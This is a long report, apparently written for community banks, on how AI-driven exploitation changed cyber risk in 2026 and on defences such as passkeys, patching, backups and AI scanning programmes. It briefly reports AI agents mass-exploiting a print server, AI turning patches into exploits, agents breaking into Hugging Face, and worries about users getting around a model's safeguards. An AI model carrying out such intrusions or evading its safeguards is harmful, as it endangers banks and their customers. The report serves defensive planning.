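An attack that began on 31 August 2026 shows how little time defenders may have to patch. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes how a single operator directed a few hundred AI agents at a print-management server that schools and offices use. The agents wrote exploits for two flaws that had become public four days earlier and took a list of targets from a service that scans the internet. They broke into the first victim less than four hours after starting, and the next morning they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The final count was 395 organisations in 48 countries, and half of the organisations were schools. The operator had used a cheap model with downloadable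 weights. Ezra and Zhang wrote for the newsletter of a technology investor that may gain from alarm about patching, but the count comes from GreyNoise, a company that monitors attack traffic.

A small bank can easily install a print server and then forget about it. The attackers could find the server through the scanning service's inventory, so they did not need the bank's own.

AI also gives banks more to list, because employees sometimes use AI services that their employer has not approved, a practice called "shadow AI". *A bank breaks its silence on its shadow-AI breach* (Pape, 2026) reported that a bank employee had uploaded customer data to an unauthorised AI app. The bank said it reached the app's vendor before a model could train on the data. A large annual study of data breaches by the telecommunications company Verizon found that shadow AI had become the third most common way for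 well-meaning employees to put data at risk in 2025. Its share had grown fourfold in a year, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

Such apps are hard to inventory, because an employee can open one in a browser without installing anything. A bank also cannot easily list the components inside software it buys. A flaw in a small open-source component may affect a dozen products, and the bank has to wait for each supplier to say whether its product is affected.

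### Why a passkey resists phishing and a code does not

In multi-factor authentication, the second proof of identity is often a six-digit code that arrives by text message or appears in an app, and soon expires.

A fake site can defeat the code by passing it on. Suppose an employee of the four-branch bank follows a link in an email to a copy of the bank's login page. She types her password, and the fake site sends it straight to the real one. The real site then requires a code, so the fake site displays the same prompt and forwards the code she enters before it expires. Because the code contains no information about where she typed it, the real site accepts it and lets the attacker in.

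A passkey replaces the code with a calculation that includes the site's address. When the employee sets one up, her phone or computer creates a pair of linked numbers called keys. The private key stays on the device, or in a password manager that copies it between her devices. The site gets the public key. The device also stores the address of the site that the pair belongs to. Each login then goes as follows:

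1. The site sends a new random number, called a challenge.
2. The browser checks the address of the page that is asking, and the device looks for a key that belongs to that address.
3. The employee approves the login with a fingerprint, her face or a PIN.
4. The device uses the private key to sign the challenge together with the address.
5. The site uses the public key to check the signature, and confirms that the challenge and the address are its own.

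On a fake site, the login fails at the second step because the device has no key for that address, even if it differs from the real one by only a single letter. Forwarding the real site's challenge doesn't help the attacker, because the browser is still at the fake address. If the attacker did get a signature, it would include the wrong address and the real site would reject it. The employee also has no code to type into the wrong page or read out to a caller.

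A security key is a small physical device that stores the private key used to log in. The user plugs it into a computer or holds it against a phone, and the private key never leaves the device. This makes it a good choice for the few people who control a bank's most important systems.

Under the login guidelines of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, no code that a person types in counts as phishing-resistant, whether it comes from a text message or an app. The guidelines require a phishing-resistant login to protect users even if they are not paying attention.

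A passkey's address check matters more now that attackers have AI. Banks used to teach employees to look for clumsy spelling and odd greetings, but a language model can write a fluent message that mentions the recipient's manager and last week's meeting. More employees will probably believe such a message, but it doesn't affect the passkey check, because the browser only compares the site's address with the one the passkey was registered for.

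### How attackers get around a strong login

Attackers who cannot fake the login page may telephone instead. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations from 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Attackers got in by telephone deception in 11% of intrusions, compared with 6% for email phishing. Some callers pretend to be an employee who has lost a phone and ask the help desk for a new login device.

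At a four-branch bank, the help desk may be one technician who knows everyone's voice. Recognising a caller's voice was once a fair safeguard, but AI can now imitate voices. The technician can hang up and call back on the number in the staff directory, or ask the employee to come in. Both are a nuisance for a locked-out employee, so managers have to back the technician when people complain.

Attackers can also steal the proof that someone has already logged in. After a login, a site gives the browser a small file called a session cookie, so that the user does not have to log in again at every click. A thief who copies the cookie from an infected computer can use the account without the passkey. Kutscher also describes thieves collecting long-lived "tokens", which let one online service use another on a customer's behalf. Shorter sessions reduce the damage but require users to log in more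 often.

The login software can also have flaws. In May 2026, Google reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working exploit for a previously unknown flaw, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The exploit bypassed the two-factor login of a popular tool for administering computers. The criminals planned to use it on a large scale, but their mistakes probably interfered with the plan. Google told the tool's maker, which issued a patch. Google inferred the use of AI from signs in the code, such as a severity score the model had made up.

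The most avoidable weakness of passkeys is a fallback to a less secure login method. If a site accepts a texted code whenever a passkey is unavailable, an attacker can use a fake site to tell the user that the passkey isn't working and ask for the code. A bank gets the full benefit of passkeys only after it turns off the weaker methods, at least for administrators and employees who can move money. It should first give each of them a second key in case they lose the first.

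### Identity and access controls

Access controls determine what people can do after they log in. The usual principle is "least privilege", meaning each account can do only what its owner's job requires.

To apply it, a bank writes down what each job needs and gives the accounts only those permissions. A teller can look up one customer at a time but cannot export the customer database. A technician reads email from an ordinary account and uses a separate one to change servers, so an infected email attachment does not immediately give an attacker control of the servers. The bank removes old permissions when somebody changes roles and closes people's accounts the day they leave. Managers check the permissions for mistakes every few months.

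Banks have long applied the same idea to money by requiring two people to release a large payment. An attacker who takes over one employee's account can prepare a fraudulent transfer but still needs a second person or account to send it.

These limits reduce the harm from a break-in that has already succeeded, and are particularly useful against fast attackers. Often one criminal group breaks in and another carries out the ransomware attack. Kutscher writes that the median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher attributes the drop to a change in how the groups work together rather than to AI. The first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so there is little left to hand over.

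Finding an intruder within a few hours could once be soon enough but may now be too late, and AI agents are likely to speed up the later stages of an attack too. Limits on an account's permissions stop an AI agent as surely as they stop a person, and they work without anyone watching.

In practice, permissions build up. For example, an employee who covers for a colleague for two weeks may keep the extra access for years. Outside companies are often slow to fix access problems too. Verizon found that only 23% of them had fully fixed gaps in multi-factor authentication on their cloud accounts, and that half of the weak passwords and faulty permission settings took close to eight months to fix, according to Help Net Security.

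Least privilege is harder for small banks to apply because it works best when several people can divide the work. If one technician runs every system, that person's administrator account has full access to all of them. The bank can at least protect the account with a security key, use it only for administration, and have someone else review its activity log.

Access controls also cannot stop an attacker who uses a stolen login the way its owner would. A loan officer's permissions, for example, allow anyone with that login to read loan files. The bank may notice if the account downloads four hundred files at three in the morning, and Kutscher recommends tools that flag such unusual behaviour. An intruder who opens ten files a day would be much harder to spot.

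### Finding and patching flaws

Patching begins with finding out that a flaw exists. Suppliers send notices, and scanners compare the software versions on the bank's computers with lists of known flaws. The federal cyber agency CISA also publishes a catalogue of flaws that attackers have already used. A technician then decides what to fix first, tries the patch on one machine to see whether it breaks anything, installs it on the rest and scans again to check that it worked.

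Banks cannot fix every flaw at once, so the order in which they fix them matters. Suppliers and researchers give each flaw a severity score, but the score does not reflect whether outsiders can reach the bank's copy of the software. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a study by the security company Rapid7 of 43 serious flaws that attackers began exploiting between July and September 2026. Attackers could exploit 34 of them without a login or any action by a user. A bank with a flaw of that kind on an internet-facing system should fix it before a higher-scoring flaw on a back-office computer.

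Installing a patch stops exploits for the flaw it fixes, including those written by AI. But attackers can also study the patch to find the flaw, which used to take an expert. Greig (2026) reported in *Google* on 30 September that Google's researchers had found hackers were getting better at using AI to do this. In November, Laurente-Ticong (2026) reported in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* that Google had discovered an AI framework designed for this purpose.

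Sometimes an attacker may not need the patch to find the flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer who knew only roughly what an unpublished flaw was. His AI agents found it from that description, and he realised he could have exploited it well before the public patch. Open-source projects normally keep a flaw secret while they prepare the fix, which is hard to do if a rumour is enough for an AI agent to find it.

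AI is also increasing the number of patches. Greig reports that monthly disclosures of new vulnerabilities rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Most will not affect a given bank, but its staff still have to check them.

### How quickly attackers exploit flaws

Rapid7 found an average of three days between the disclosure of a serious flaw and its first exploitation, and 71% of the exploitation it tracked took place within a week. Google's estimate of the average fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024 and minus seven days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The negative figures mean that, on average, attackers began before a patch was available.

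These averages cover only flaws that attackers exploited, and the times for individual flaws vary widely. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts 495 flaws that the company added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 116 of them by the day the flaws were published and another 75 within the next 31 days. For 156 flaws, the first evidence of exploitation came later in the first year, and for the other 148 it came after more than a year.

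Nearly a third of the newly exploited flaws were over a year old. Patching every computer, even slowly, would have protected a bank from most of those, but a bank that patched quickly might still have been exposed if it missed two computers.

Attackers seem to have become faster at exploiting published flaws without relying more on secret ones. The median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on VulnCheck's list fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. The share of those flaws that attackers exploited on or before publication day also fell, from 28.93% to 23.43%. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, and similarly attributed the increase mainly to rapid attacks on the riskiest flaws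 rather than a surge in unknown ones.

It is uncertain how much of this is due to AI. Only 8% of the threat reports that Rapid7 tracked described an operational use of AI. According to Pogorelec, Christiaan Beek, who leads the company's intelligence work, complained that presentations to boards often confuse the boom in AI-driven discovery of flaws with actual exploitation, "which hasn't materialized". The 8% may be too low, since a victim often cannot tell who or what wrote an exploit, but it is some evidence against the idea that AI was behind most attacks by the autumn.

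### How long organisations take to patch

Verizon found that the median time to fully patch a vulnerability rose to 43 days, from 32 the year before. Across about 13,000 organisations, only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue were fully fixed, down from 38%. Verizon attributes the slowdown to the growing number of flaws. The study covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, before Mythos.

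The credit-rating company Moody's found that patching took longer. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to exploit and 107 days for others. The figures date from February 2026 and cover flaws from the previous two years. Moody's warned that smaller companies could become more worthwhile targets as AI lowers the cost of an attack.

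The security company Qualys, which supplied data to Verizon, gives a median of nine days from detecting a flaw to closing it. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) does not reconcile this with Verizon's figure of 43 days. The figures probably differ because Qualys counts each affected machine separately, while Verizon measures the time until an organisation has fixed the flaw everywhere. If a bank patches 48 of its 50 computers in a week but doesn't find the last two until the sixth week, the median time per machine is a week at most, but the bank as a whole takes about six weeks. Until then, an attacker could use the flaw to get in through either of the two unpatched computers.

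Even on Qualys's figures, 35% of machines with a known exploited flaw were still unpatched after 28 days, up from 27% a year earlier. According to Information Security Buzz, roughly 60 to 70% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue remained unpatched in the first week, however mature an organisation's security was. Abbasi concludes that manual patching has reached a limit and that organisations need automatic repairs. Qualys has an interest in that conclusion because it sells software for this, but the data do suggest that asking the same people to work harder will not be enough.

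None of these figures is specific to community banks. A four-branch bank has far fewer machines to patch than a large company, but also fewer people to patch them.

### A worked example

Suppose 20 serious flaws a month affect a bank's systems, and the bank patches each one 30 days after disclosure. The number of unpatched flaws at any time is the number that arrive each month multiplied by the number of months each waits for a patch. Here, that is 20 flaws a month times one month, or 20 unpatched flaws.

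An unpatched flaw is dangerous once an exploit exists. If a bank takes 30 days to patch each flaw and exploits appear 20 days after disclosure, each flaw is exploitable for 10 days. With 20 new flaws every 30 days, about 7 are exploitable at any time. If exploits appear after one day, each flaw is exploitable for 29 days, and the number nearly triples to about 19, even though the bank patches as quickly as before.

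| New flaws a month | Days until an exploit exists | Days until the bank patches | Flaws exploitable at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 30 | about 7 |
| 20 | 1 | 30 | about 19 |
| 20 | 1 | 5 | about 3 |
| 40 | 1 | 5 | about 5 |

Patching in five days cuts the figure to about 3. If the number of new flaws then doubles, as worldwide disclosures did between January and August 2026, the figure goes back up to about 5, even though the bank still patches in five days.

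A bank that cannot patch everything in five days could still reduce its exposure by patching internet-facing systems first. Suppose 5 of the 20 monthly flaws are on those systems, and the bank patches them in two days and the rest in 30. Each of the 5 is exploitable for one day, so on average the bank has an exploitable internet-facing flaw on about one day in six. If it took 30 days to patch those flaws too, about five would be exploitable at any time. More than a dozen flaws inside the network would remain exploitable, but an attacker would first have to get in some other way.

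The example exaggerates the danger in one respect, because it assumes that somebody writes an exploit for every flaw. Attackers had used only about 1% of the flaws that AI had discovered, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A bank cannot know in advance which flaws attackers will use, though CISA's catalogue and the supplier's warnings give it some idea.

### Are the basics enough?

There is good evidence that basic security would stop most attacks of the kind banks have faced so far. Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI, and Kutscher writes that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from "fundamental human and systemic failures". Verizon attributes 31% of the incidents it studied to exploited software flaws and 13% to stolen passwords and other credentials, according to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities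 Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026). The defences Bowman named address both causes. In November 2026, Britain's cyber agency took a similar view of the AI-assisted attacks it had seen.

This evidence describes what attackers did while many organisations were neglecting the basics, and attackers generally use the easiest way in. If most banks patched within days and used passkeys, some attackers would give up and others would turn to methods that these measures do not stop. That would still be an improvement because the harder methods take more effort, but AI is reducing that effort.

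The clearest gap in these defences is flaws that have no patch yet. If exploits appeared a week before each patch, the invented bank would have about 5 exploitable flaws at any time, even if it installed every patch within minutes. In October 2026, news leaked of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Ezra and Zhang report that attackers were trying to exploit them on Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the fix came out and four days before the public disclosure, so even a bank with a perfect patching record could have been a victim.

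The other basics somewhat reduce the damage from an unpatched flaw, though none removes it. A bank can turn off services it doesn't need and keep administration pages off the internet, so that attackers can reach fewer unknown flaws. With an inventory, it can identify which websites to take offline while it waits for a patch. Access controls may confine an intruder to one server.

Stolen credentials that still work are another gap. Some criminals use malware called "infostealers" to copy passwords and session cookies from infected computers, then sell the stolen data to ransomware groups. Of the ransomware victims whose credentials had leaked, half had the leak within 95 days of the attack, according to Help Net Security. A bank that learns of a leak in time can change the passwords and end every open session. Employees' home computers are a common weak point because the bank's technicians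 don't control them.

The third gap is old equipment. A machine that reads cheques may work only with an operating system whose maker stopped issuing patches years ago, and a replacement may cost more than the bank's yearly security budget. Abbasi found that about 9% of the known exploited flaws on machines in the Qualys data had no prospect of being fixed soon. Banks usually isolate such a machine by putting it on its own section of the network and allowing only the one connection it needs. The isolation fails if somebody opens a second connection for convenience and forgets to close it.

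Routers and the devices that let employees connect from home present a similar problem, because they often cannot run the software that detects intruders. Kutscher describes spies who stayed in such devices for nearly 400 days. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so when they discover an intrusion that long, they have no record of how it began. Keeping logs longer is cheap compared with most security measures, and a small bank could ask its suppliers to do it.

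Outside companies were involved in nearly half of the breaches that Verizon studied, so a bank can carry out all four defences well and still be harmed by a breach involving a supplier, such as its core processor.

Basic security is therefore a sensible first priority for a small bank, and probably the best use of its next dollar. But it does not guarantee protection, and even basic measures can be hard to carry out, as the patching figures show. Bowman described these measures as a starting point, which fits the evidence.

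### Backups and recovery plans

Some attacks will succeed, so banks also need a way to restore their systems. The four measures Bao lists do not include backups, though Bowman mentioned them in 2024. Pritchett (2025), an OCC examiner's presentation in *Cybersecurity and Data Privacy*, recommends off-site backups, patching and multi-factor authentication, as well as testing the backups and incident plans.

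Ordinary backups may not be enough, mainly because of ransomware. Ransomware groups make more money if the victim cannot recover, so in 2025 they increasingly attacked the backups themselves. Kutscher reports that they deleted backups from cloud storage and attacked the software that runs many virtual computers on one machine, which can disable all of those computers at once.

A bank can make its backups harder to erase by storing some copies in a form that nobody, including an administrator, can change or delete for a set period. It can also give the backup system its own logins, separate from those of the rest of the bank, so that an attacker who has taken over a technician's main account cannot use it to erase the copies.

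A bank also has to decide how much data it can lose and how long its systems can be down. The "recovery point" is how old the restored data can be. Suppose the four-branch bank copies its own records at 2 a.m. every day and ransomware locks them at 4 p.m. The bank will lose 14 hours of work, which employees will have to reconstruct from paper, email and the core processor's records. The "recovery time" is how long the systems can be down. If the plan says eight hours and the restoration takes three days, the branches may go more than two and a half days without information they expected to have.

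Only a test will reveal such a difference. The technician restores a server from the backup onto spare equipment, times it, and checks that the software starts and the totals match. Tests often reveal mundane problems, such as a password stored only on the failed server. Davis Wright Tremaine expects New York's examiners to ask whether firms have tested that their backups are intact, cannot be altered and can be restored.

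A bank's latest backup may contain the attacker's back door as well as the bank's data, because intruders in Mandiant's cases had typically been inside for 14 days before anyone noticed. The bank therefore needs older copies too, and it has to close the attacker's original way in before it reconnects anything. Otherwise the same attacker, or an AI agent running the same exploit, could get back in within minutes.

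A recovery plan covers the decisions people make badly under pressure. It names who may shut down online banking, who calls the core processor, the insurer and the regulators, and how branches will serve customers in the meantime. The bank should keep a copy on paper because an attack may lock the electronic one. It can also rehearse a payday without computers and work out, for instance, how much cash each customer may withdraw when nobody can see a balance.

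Good backups can let a bank restore its files without paying a ransom. In Verizon's data, 69% of ransomware victims did not pay. Backups do not help if a thief copies customer statements and threatens to publish them. The bank then has to rely on having limited what one stolen account could reach.

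## AI as a defensive tool, and what small banks can use

Bowman told the Denver workshop that AI is a defensive tool as well as a risk. Banks and their suppliers can use it to find and fix flaws in their own code, sort security alerts and catch fraud. There is good evidence that AI finds flaws, but much less for the other uses. Community banks can do little of the flaw-finding themselves because they rarely have the source code of the software they use.

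### Finding and fixing flaws

Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic published that comparison on 22 May 2026, along with results from the internet company Cloudflare, which found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, including 400 of high or critical severity. Cloudflare's team considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers.

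The security company Palo Alto Networks usually announces fewer than five vulnerabilities a month. It announced 26 in a single notice on 13 May, according to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*.

All three companies make software and could search their own code. Large banks also write much of their own software and can do the same, although none of these figures comes from a bank.

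AI can also draft fixes for vulnerabilities. Anthropic sells Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and suggests patches. In its first three weeks, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, with a model that was already on general sale. Anthropic did not break this figure down by severity, so it may include many minor fixes. A person has to approve each patch, which is sensible for a bank because a faulty change to a payment system could stop payments, just as an attack could.

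### Sorting alerts and catching fraud

A bank's security software raises an alert when something looks odd, such as an employee logging in from another country. Most alerts are harmless, and a lone technician may not have time to read them all. An AI system can read each alert alongside related records, group those that belong together and put the most worrying first. FS-ISAC, the financial industry's group for sharing information about threats, recommends this in *Preparing the Enterprise for AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (2026). Its advice on choosing a model was to "use what you can get".

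The best measurement of how much AI speeds up defenders' work comes from outside banking. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 events in hours rather than days. *When machines attack*, a Bank for International Settlements paper by Crisanto, Currat and Yong (2026), cites this as an example of AI's value to defenders.

Reconstructing what an intruder did within hours is useful, but that may be too slow to stop the intruder. CrowdStrike found that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first system they entered to others. To stop them within that time, a bank's AI system would have to disconnect suspicious computers without human approval, at least at night. The bank would then have to accept that a false alarm might occasionally cut off a teller in the middle of a transaction.

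Anthropic gives one example of Mythos Preview helping a bank detect and stop fraud. An attacker had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls to try to obtain a $1.5 million wire transfer. One success is not enough to judge how many frauds the model missed or how many honest payments it flagged.

Fraud detection may still be the easiest AI tool for a small bank to buy, since it relies on payment records rather than source code. Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor as Vice Chair for Supervision, told a community banking conference that more firms now sell such tools and that competition has made them cheaper, according to Banking Dive.

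### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began Project Glasswing with eleven outside partners, of which JPMorganChase was the only bank. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, according to Anthropic. The company favoured software makers because fixing a widely used product protects everyone who installs the fix, so a community bank could benefit even if it isn't part of the programme.

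In June, Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Crisanto and colleagues list the New York Stock Exchange and Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks, among those with access.

After a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Anthropic did not report how many they had fixed. It gave more detail about its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects, as of 22 May:

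| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's initial estimate | 6,202 |
| Findings that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those, at any severity | 1,587 |
| Real flaws that were high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reports to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patches | 75 |

Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send findings before anyone had checked them, so the 530 reports include unchecked findings. The number of patches was low partly because Anthropic had only just sent many of the reports. By convention, maintainers get 90 days before the finder publishes a flaw. Several maintainers also told Anthropic they were overloaded, and some asked it to slow down.

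In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security commentator Schneier found the low number of patches suspicious and objected that Anthropic had asked the public to trust it without providing the details. He also rejected the common belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger almost five months after the launch. By then Anthropic had 26,153 findings of all severities, and 2,736 of them had reached the ledger. Maintainers had fixed 202. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes, and Garrity could not reconcile the two counts. Even the higher count is 1.6% of all findings.

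Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells help deciding which flaws to fix first. He doubts Anthropic's statement that over 91% of the findings it checked were real, because the ledger had more withdrawn or duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones. This comparison is a little unfair, since withdrawing a report takes less time than writing and testing a patch. The withdrawn and duplicate findings make up 9% of the ledger, close to the error rate Anthropic's figure implies. But most of the reports were still open, so more could turn out to be wrong.

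### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. The program relaxed restrictions on OpenAI's main model, which was sold to everyone, for security workers whose identity and purpose the company had checked. Anthropic, by contrast, had kept its strongest model from the public.

Seven banks had signed up by 16 April, none of them a community bank: Bank of America, BNY, Citi, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and US Bank. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists them alongside the asset manager BlackRock and several security companies. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in free use of its models, initially for security companies and researchers.

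By May there were three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a published flaw. Suppose a bank has installed a patch and its security tester wants an exploit to check that the patch works. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write one, but offers safer help such as a tool that looks for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the same model writes an exploit that the tester can run in a laboratory. A separate version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, will also attack a live system if the tester has permission.

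OpenAI did not expect GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5. It had mainly trained the model to refuse fewer requests. OpenAI did not say in either announcement how many flaws had been found and fixed, so its programme is harder to judge than Glasswing.

### Why finding more flaws may not make a bank safer

Finding a flaw does not make the bank safer until someone repairs it or blocks access to it. Meanwhile, the list of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to a thief. The search also takes programmers' time, because they have to check each finding.

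Suppose a bank's programmers can repair ten flaws a week and an AI tool finds 200 in its first scan. They would want to fix the serious ones first, but the tool may not be good at identifying them. Garrity looked at findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave that rating to only 51.3%.

If the bank's tool overrated flaws to the same extent, it would label 183 of the 200 as serious when only about 103 were. The programmers could repair those 103 in ten weeks. If they relied on the tool's labels, they would need 18 weeks to repair all 183, and some serious flaws would wait behind minor ones. A better tool might find 400 flaws and make the queue longer. The bank would gain more from a second team of programmers, or from a person who could sort the list well, than from a better tool.

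However, a bank would not be safer if it stopped looking for flaws. In 18 of the cases on Anthropic's ledger, maintainers had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it, so other people can evidently find the same flaws, and some of those people may be attackers. A bank that knows about a flaw can also turn off the affected feature while it waits for the repair. Scanning helps most when programmers do it before they release new code, because customers then never use the faulty version.

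### What the largest banks did

The largest banks treated the list of repairs as a staffing problem as well as a software one. Noonan and colleagues described secretive teams doing this work, and reported that many banks were dealing directly with federal intelligence agencies to map the threats. The only public figure for the size of any of these teams is Jamie Dimon's estimate that JPMorgan had hundreds of people on the work full time.

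Even these banks could not make all the repairs themselves. Dimon said JPMorgan was working with other banks and its suppliers. Goldman Sachs chief executive David Solomon said his bank was working closely with Anthropic and "all of our security vendors", according to The Next Web's *US regulators pause bank cyber exams*.

Some banks avoided relying on one AI company. BNY's chief executive, Robin Vince, told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the bank had early access to both Anthropic's and OpenAI's cyber models by mid-April. He said the AI companies wanted feedback and real-world testing in return. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 to British and Japanese banks that were still waiting for Anthropic's Mythos in June, according to Cyber Daily's *Japanese and UK banks look to OpenAI as Anthropic denies Mythos access* (2026).

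An interruption in June gave foreign banks a reason to have a second supplier. On 12 June, a US export control order led Anthropic to cut off foreign users from its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The government was worried that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find flaws. It lifted the order on 1 July, after Anthropic added a new safeguard. A foreign bank that depended on either model would have lost part of its defences for almost three weeks.

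### Community banks and their core processors

Small banks began asking for a place in these programmes within days of the Mythos announcement. The Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA), their main trade group, contacted members of Project Glasswing and raised its concerns with the Treasury and the White House. It also set up an AI task force with nearly 100 bankers from 39 states (ICBA, 2026).

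Until May, a nondisclosure agreement prevented Glasswing partners from sharing their findings outside the programme. Anthropic then dropped the restriction, and Representative Josh Gottheimer, who had pressed for the change, urged OpenAI to do the same. JPMorgan could now warn a community bank about a flaw in software that both used, but it was not required to. A small bank that received a warning would often still have to wait for someone else to patch the software.

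Small banks usually rely on a core processor for these tools. Three companies, FIS, Fiserv and Jack Henry, have large shares of the market, according to the Kansas City Fed's *Market structure of core banking services providers*. FIS has chosen to work with Anthropic, Fiserv with OpenAI, and Jack Henry with Google. Jack Henry's deal is meant to help defend 7,400 institutions, Pape (2026) reported in July in *Jack Henry is using Google AI to defend 7,400 institutions*.

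These deals probably matter more to community banks than joining Glasswing would have. A good scan at one processor can protect thousands of banks, including those that have never used AI, but a flaw the processor's tool misses remains in all of them.

A small bank has little power to demand such a scan. Changing processors means moving every account to new software, so a threat to leave is rarely convincing. PYMNTS's *Community Banks’ Biggest Third-Party Risk Is the Vendor They Can’t Replace* (2026) describes two regulatory actions of 11 September as a sign that regulators recognise this problem.

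In *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI* (Ni, 2026), some community bankers say regulatory standards should account for the extra risk they face as they rely on suppliers for AI. This is compatible with Bowman's lighter approach to small banks, because the standards could apply to suppliers much larger than the banks they serve.

### One flaw, from the core processor to the bank

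Suppose the missing check on the four-branch bank's statement page is in software that its core processor supplies to 300 banks. The bank does not have the code, so it cannot scan it. Even if Anthropic approved the bank to use one of its strongest models, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) would limit that use to the bank's own code and systems. The processor can scan the code, or hire a security company that has Anthropic's approval to do such work for customers. An attacker can find the flaw without the code by experimenting on the live page.

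One Monday, the processor's AI tool reports the missing check. A programmer confirms it by logging in as one test customer and opening another's statement. The repair is harder than it looks because married couples share accounts and a bookkeeper may have permission to see several, so a careless fix would lock out legitimate customers. Writing and testing the patch takes two weeks, which is also Anthropic's average for serious flaws in open-source software.

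The bank can do nothing during those two weeks because it doesn't know about the flaw. The federal notification rule covers incidents that disrupt a processor's services, so the processor doesn't have to report a flaw that nobody has exploited. Unless the bank's contract requires an earlier warning, the bank will learn of the flaw when the patch arrives. With a warning, it could turn off online statements and mail paper ones instead. But the processor has a reason not to give one, because news sent to 300 banks could easily leak.

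If the processor runs the software on its own computers, it can install the patch for all its hosted banks at once. A bank that runs its own copy has to test and install the patch itself. An attacker who obtains the patch can study it to find the flaw it fixes, so a bank that takes another 30 days to install it may be in more danger than before the release. AI has shortened the search for the flaw, which might otherwise have taken years, but it hasn't sped up the technician who has to test and install the patch at the bank.

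Somebody should then check whether an attacker used the flaw before the repair. One login that opened many customers' statements would be the sign, and AI is well suited to looking for such patterns. If the processor keeps the logs, the bank has to ask the processor to search them. Federal examiners can ask the processor how long each stage took, but they cannot repair the software.

### What a small bank could use by late 2026

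Access had become much easier by the autumn. On 21 August, Anthropic let business customers on its Enterprise plan run Claude Security scans with Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that these customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot give the model other instructions. This restriction would make it harder for a criminal who signed up to obtain an exploit, while still giving customers much of the benefit.

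On 6 October, Anthropic opened a larger programme with three levels of access. All three include Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, and newer models as they come out. Individuals can apply only for the lowest level, Defense Access. The highest, Specialized Access, requires a detailed review with the US government, and Glasswing's existing members moved to it automatically. A community bank could apply and might get an answer within seven business days.

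Applicants need good basic security. Anthropic gave Defense Access users until 15 December to adopt phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, and OpenAI introduced a similar requirement in June for its most permissive models. A bank that has ignored Bowman's advice on logins may therefore be unable to get the best AI tools.

Most community banks have little need for this access, because they write little code. Their technicians can do more with ordinary models, which Anthropic allows anyone to use for sorting alerts and reviewing their own code. For example, a technician could give a model the bank's inventory and the week's security notices, and ask which apply. This could save hours of reading, although the technician should check the model's answers about any system that faces the internet. The technician should also use a service that the bank has approved, since the inventory would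 help an attacker too.

A bank can also hire a security company that uses the stronger models. In October, Anthropic was accepting applications to the new programme from companies whose own staff would run the model for customers, but not yet for products that customers would operate themselves. Hiring such a company may suit a bank that has trouble recruiting security specialists. Community Banking Connections' *Cybersecurity Threats and the Risk Posed to Community Banks* notes that larger banks can offer them better pay.

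### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

Defenders have two main advantages. They have the source code, which makes flaws easier to find, and they got the best models first. In July, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open models, which anyone can download and run without safeguards, were four to seven months behind the best closed ones.

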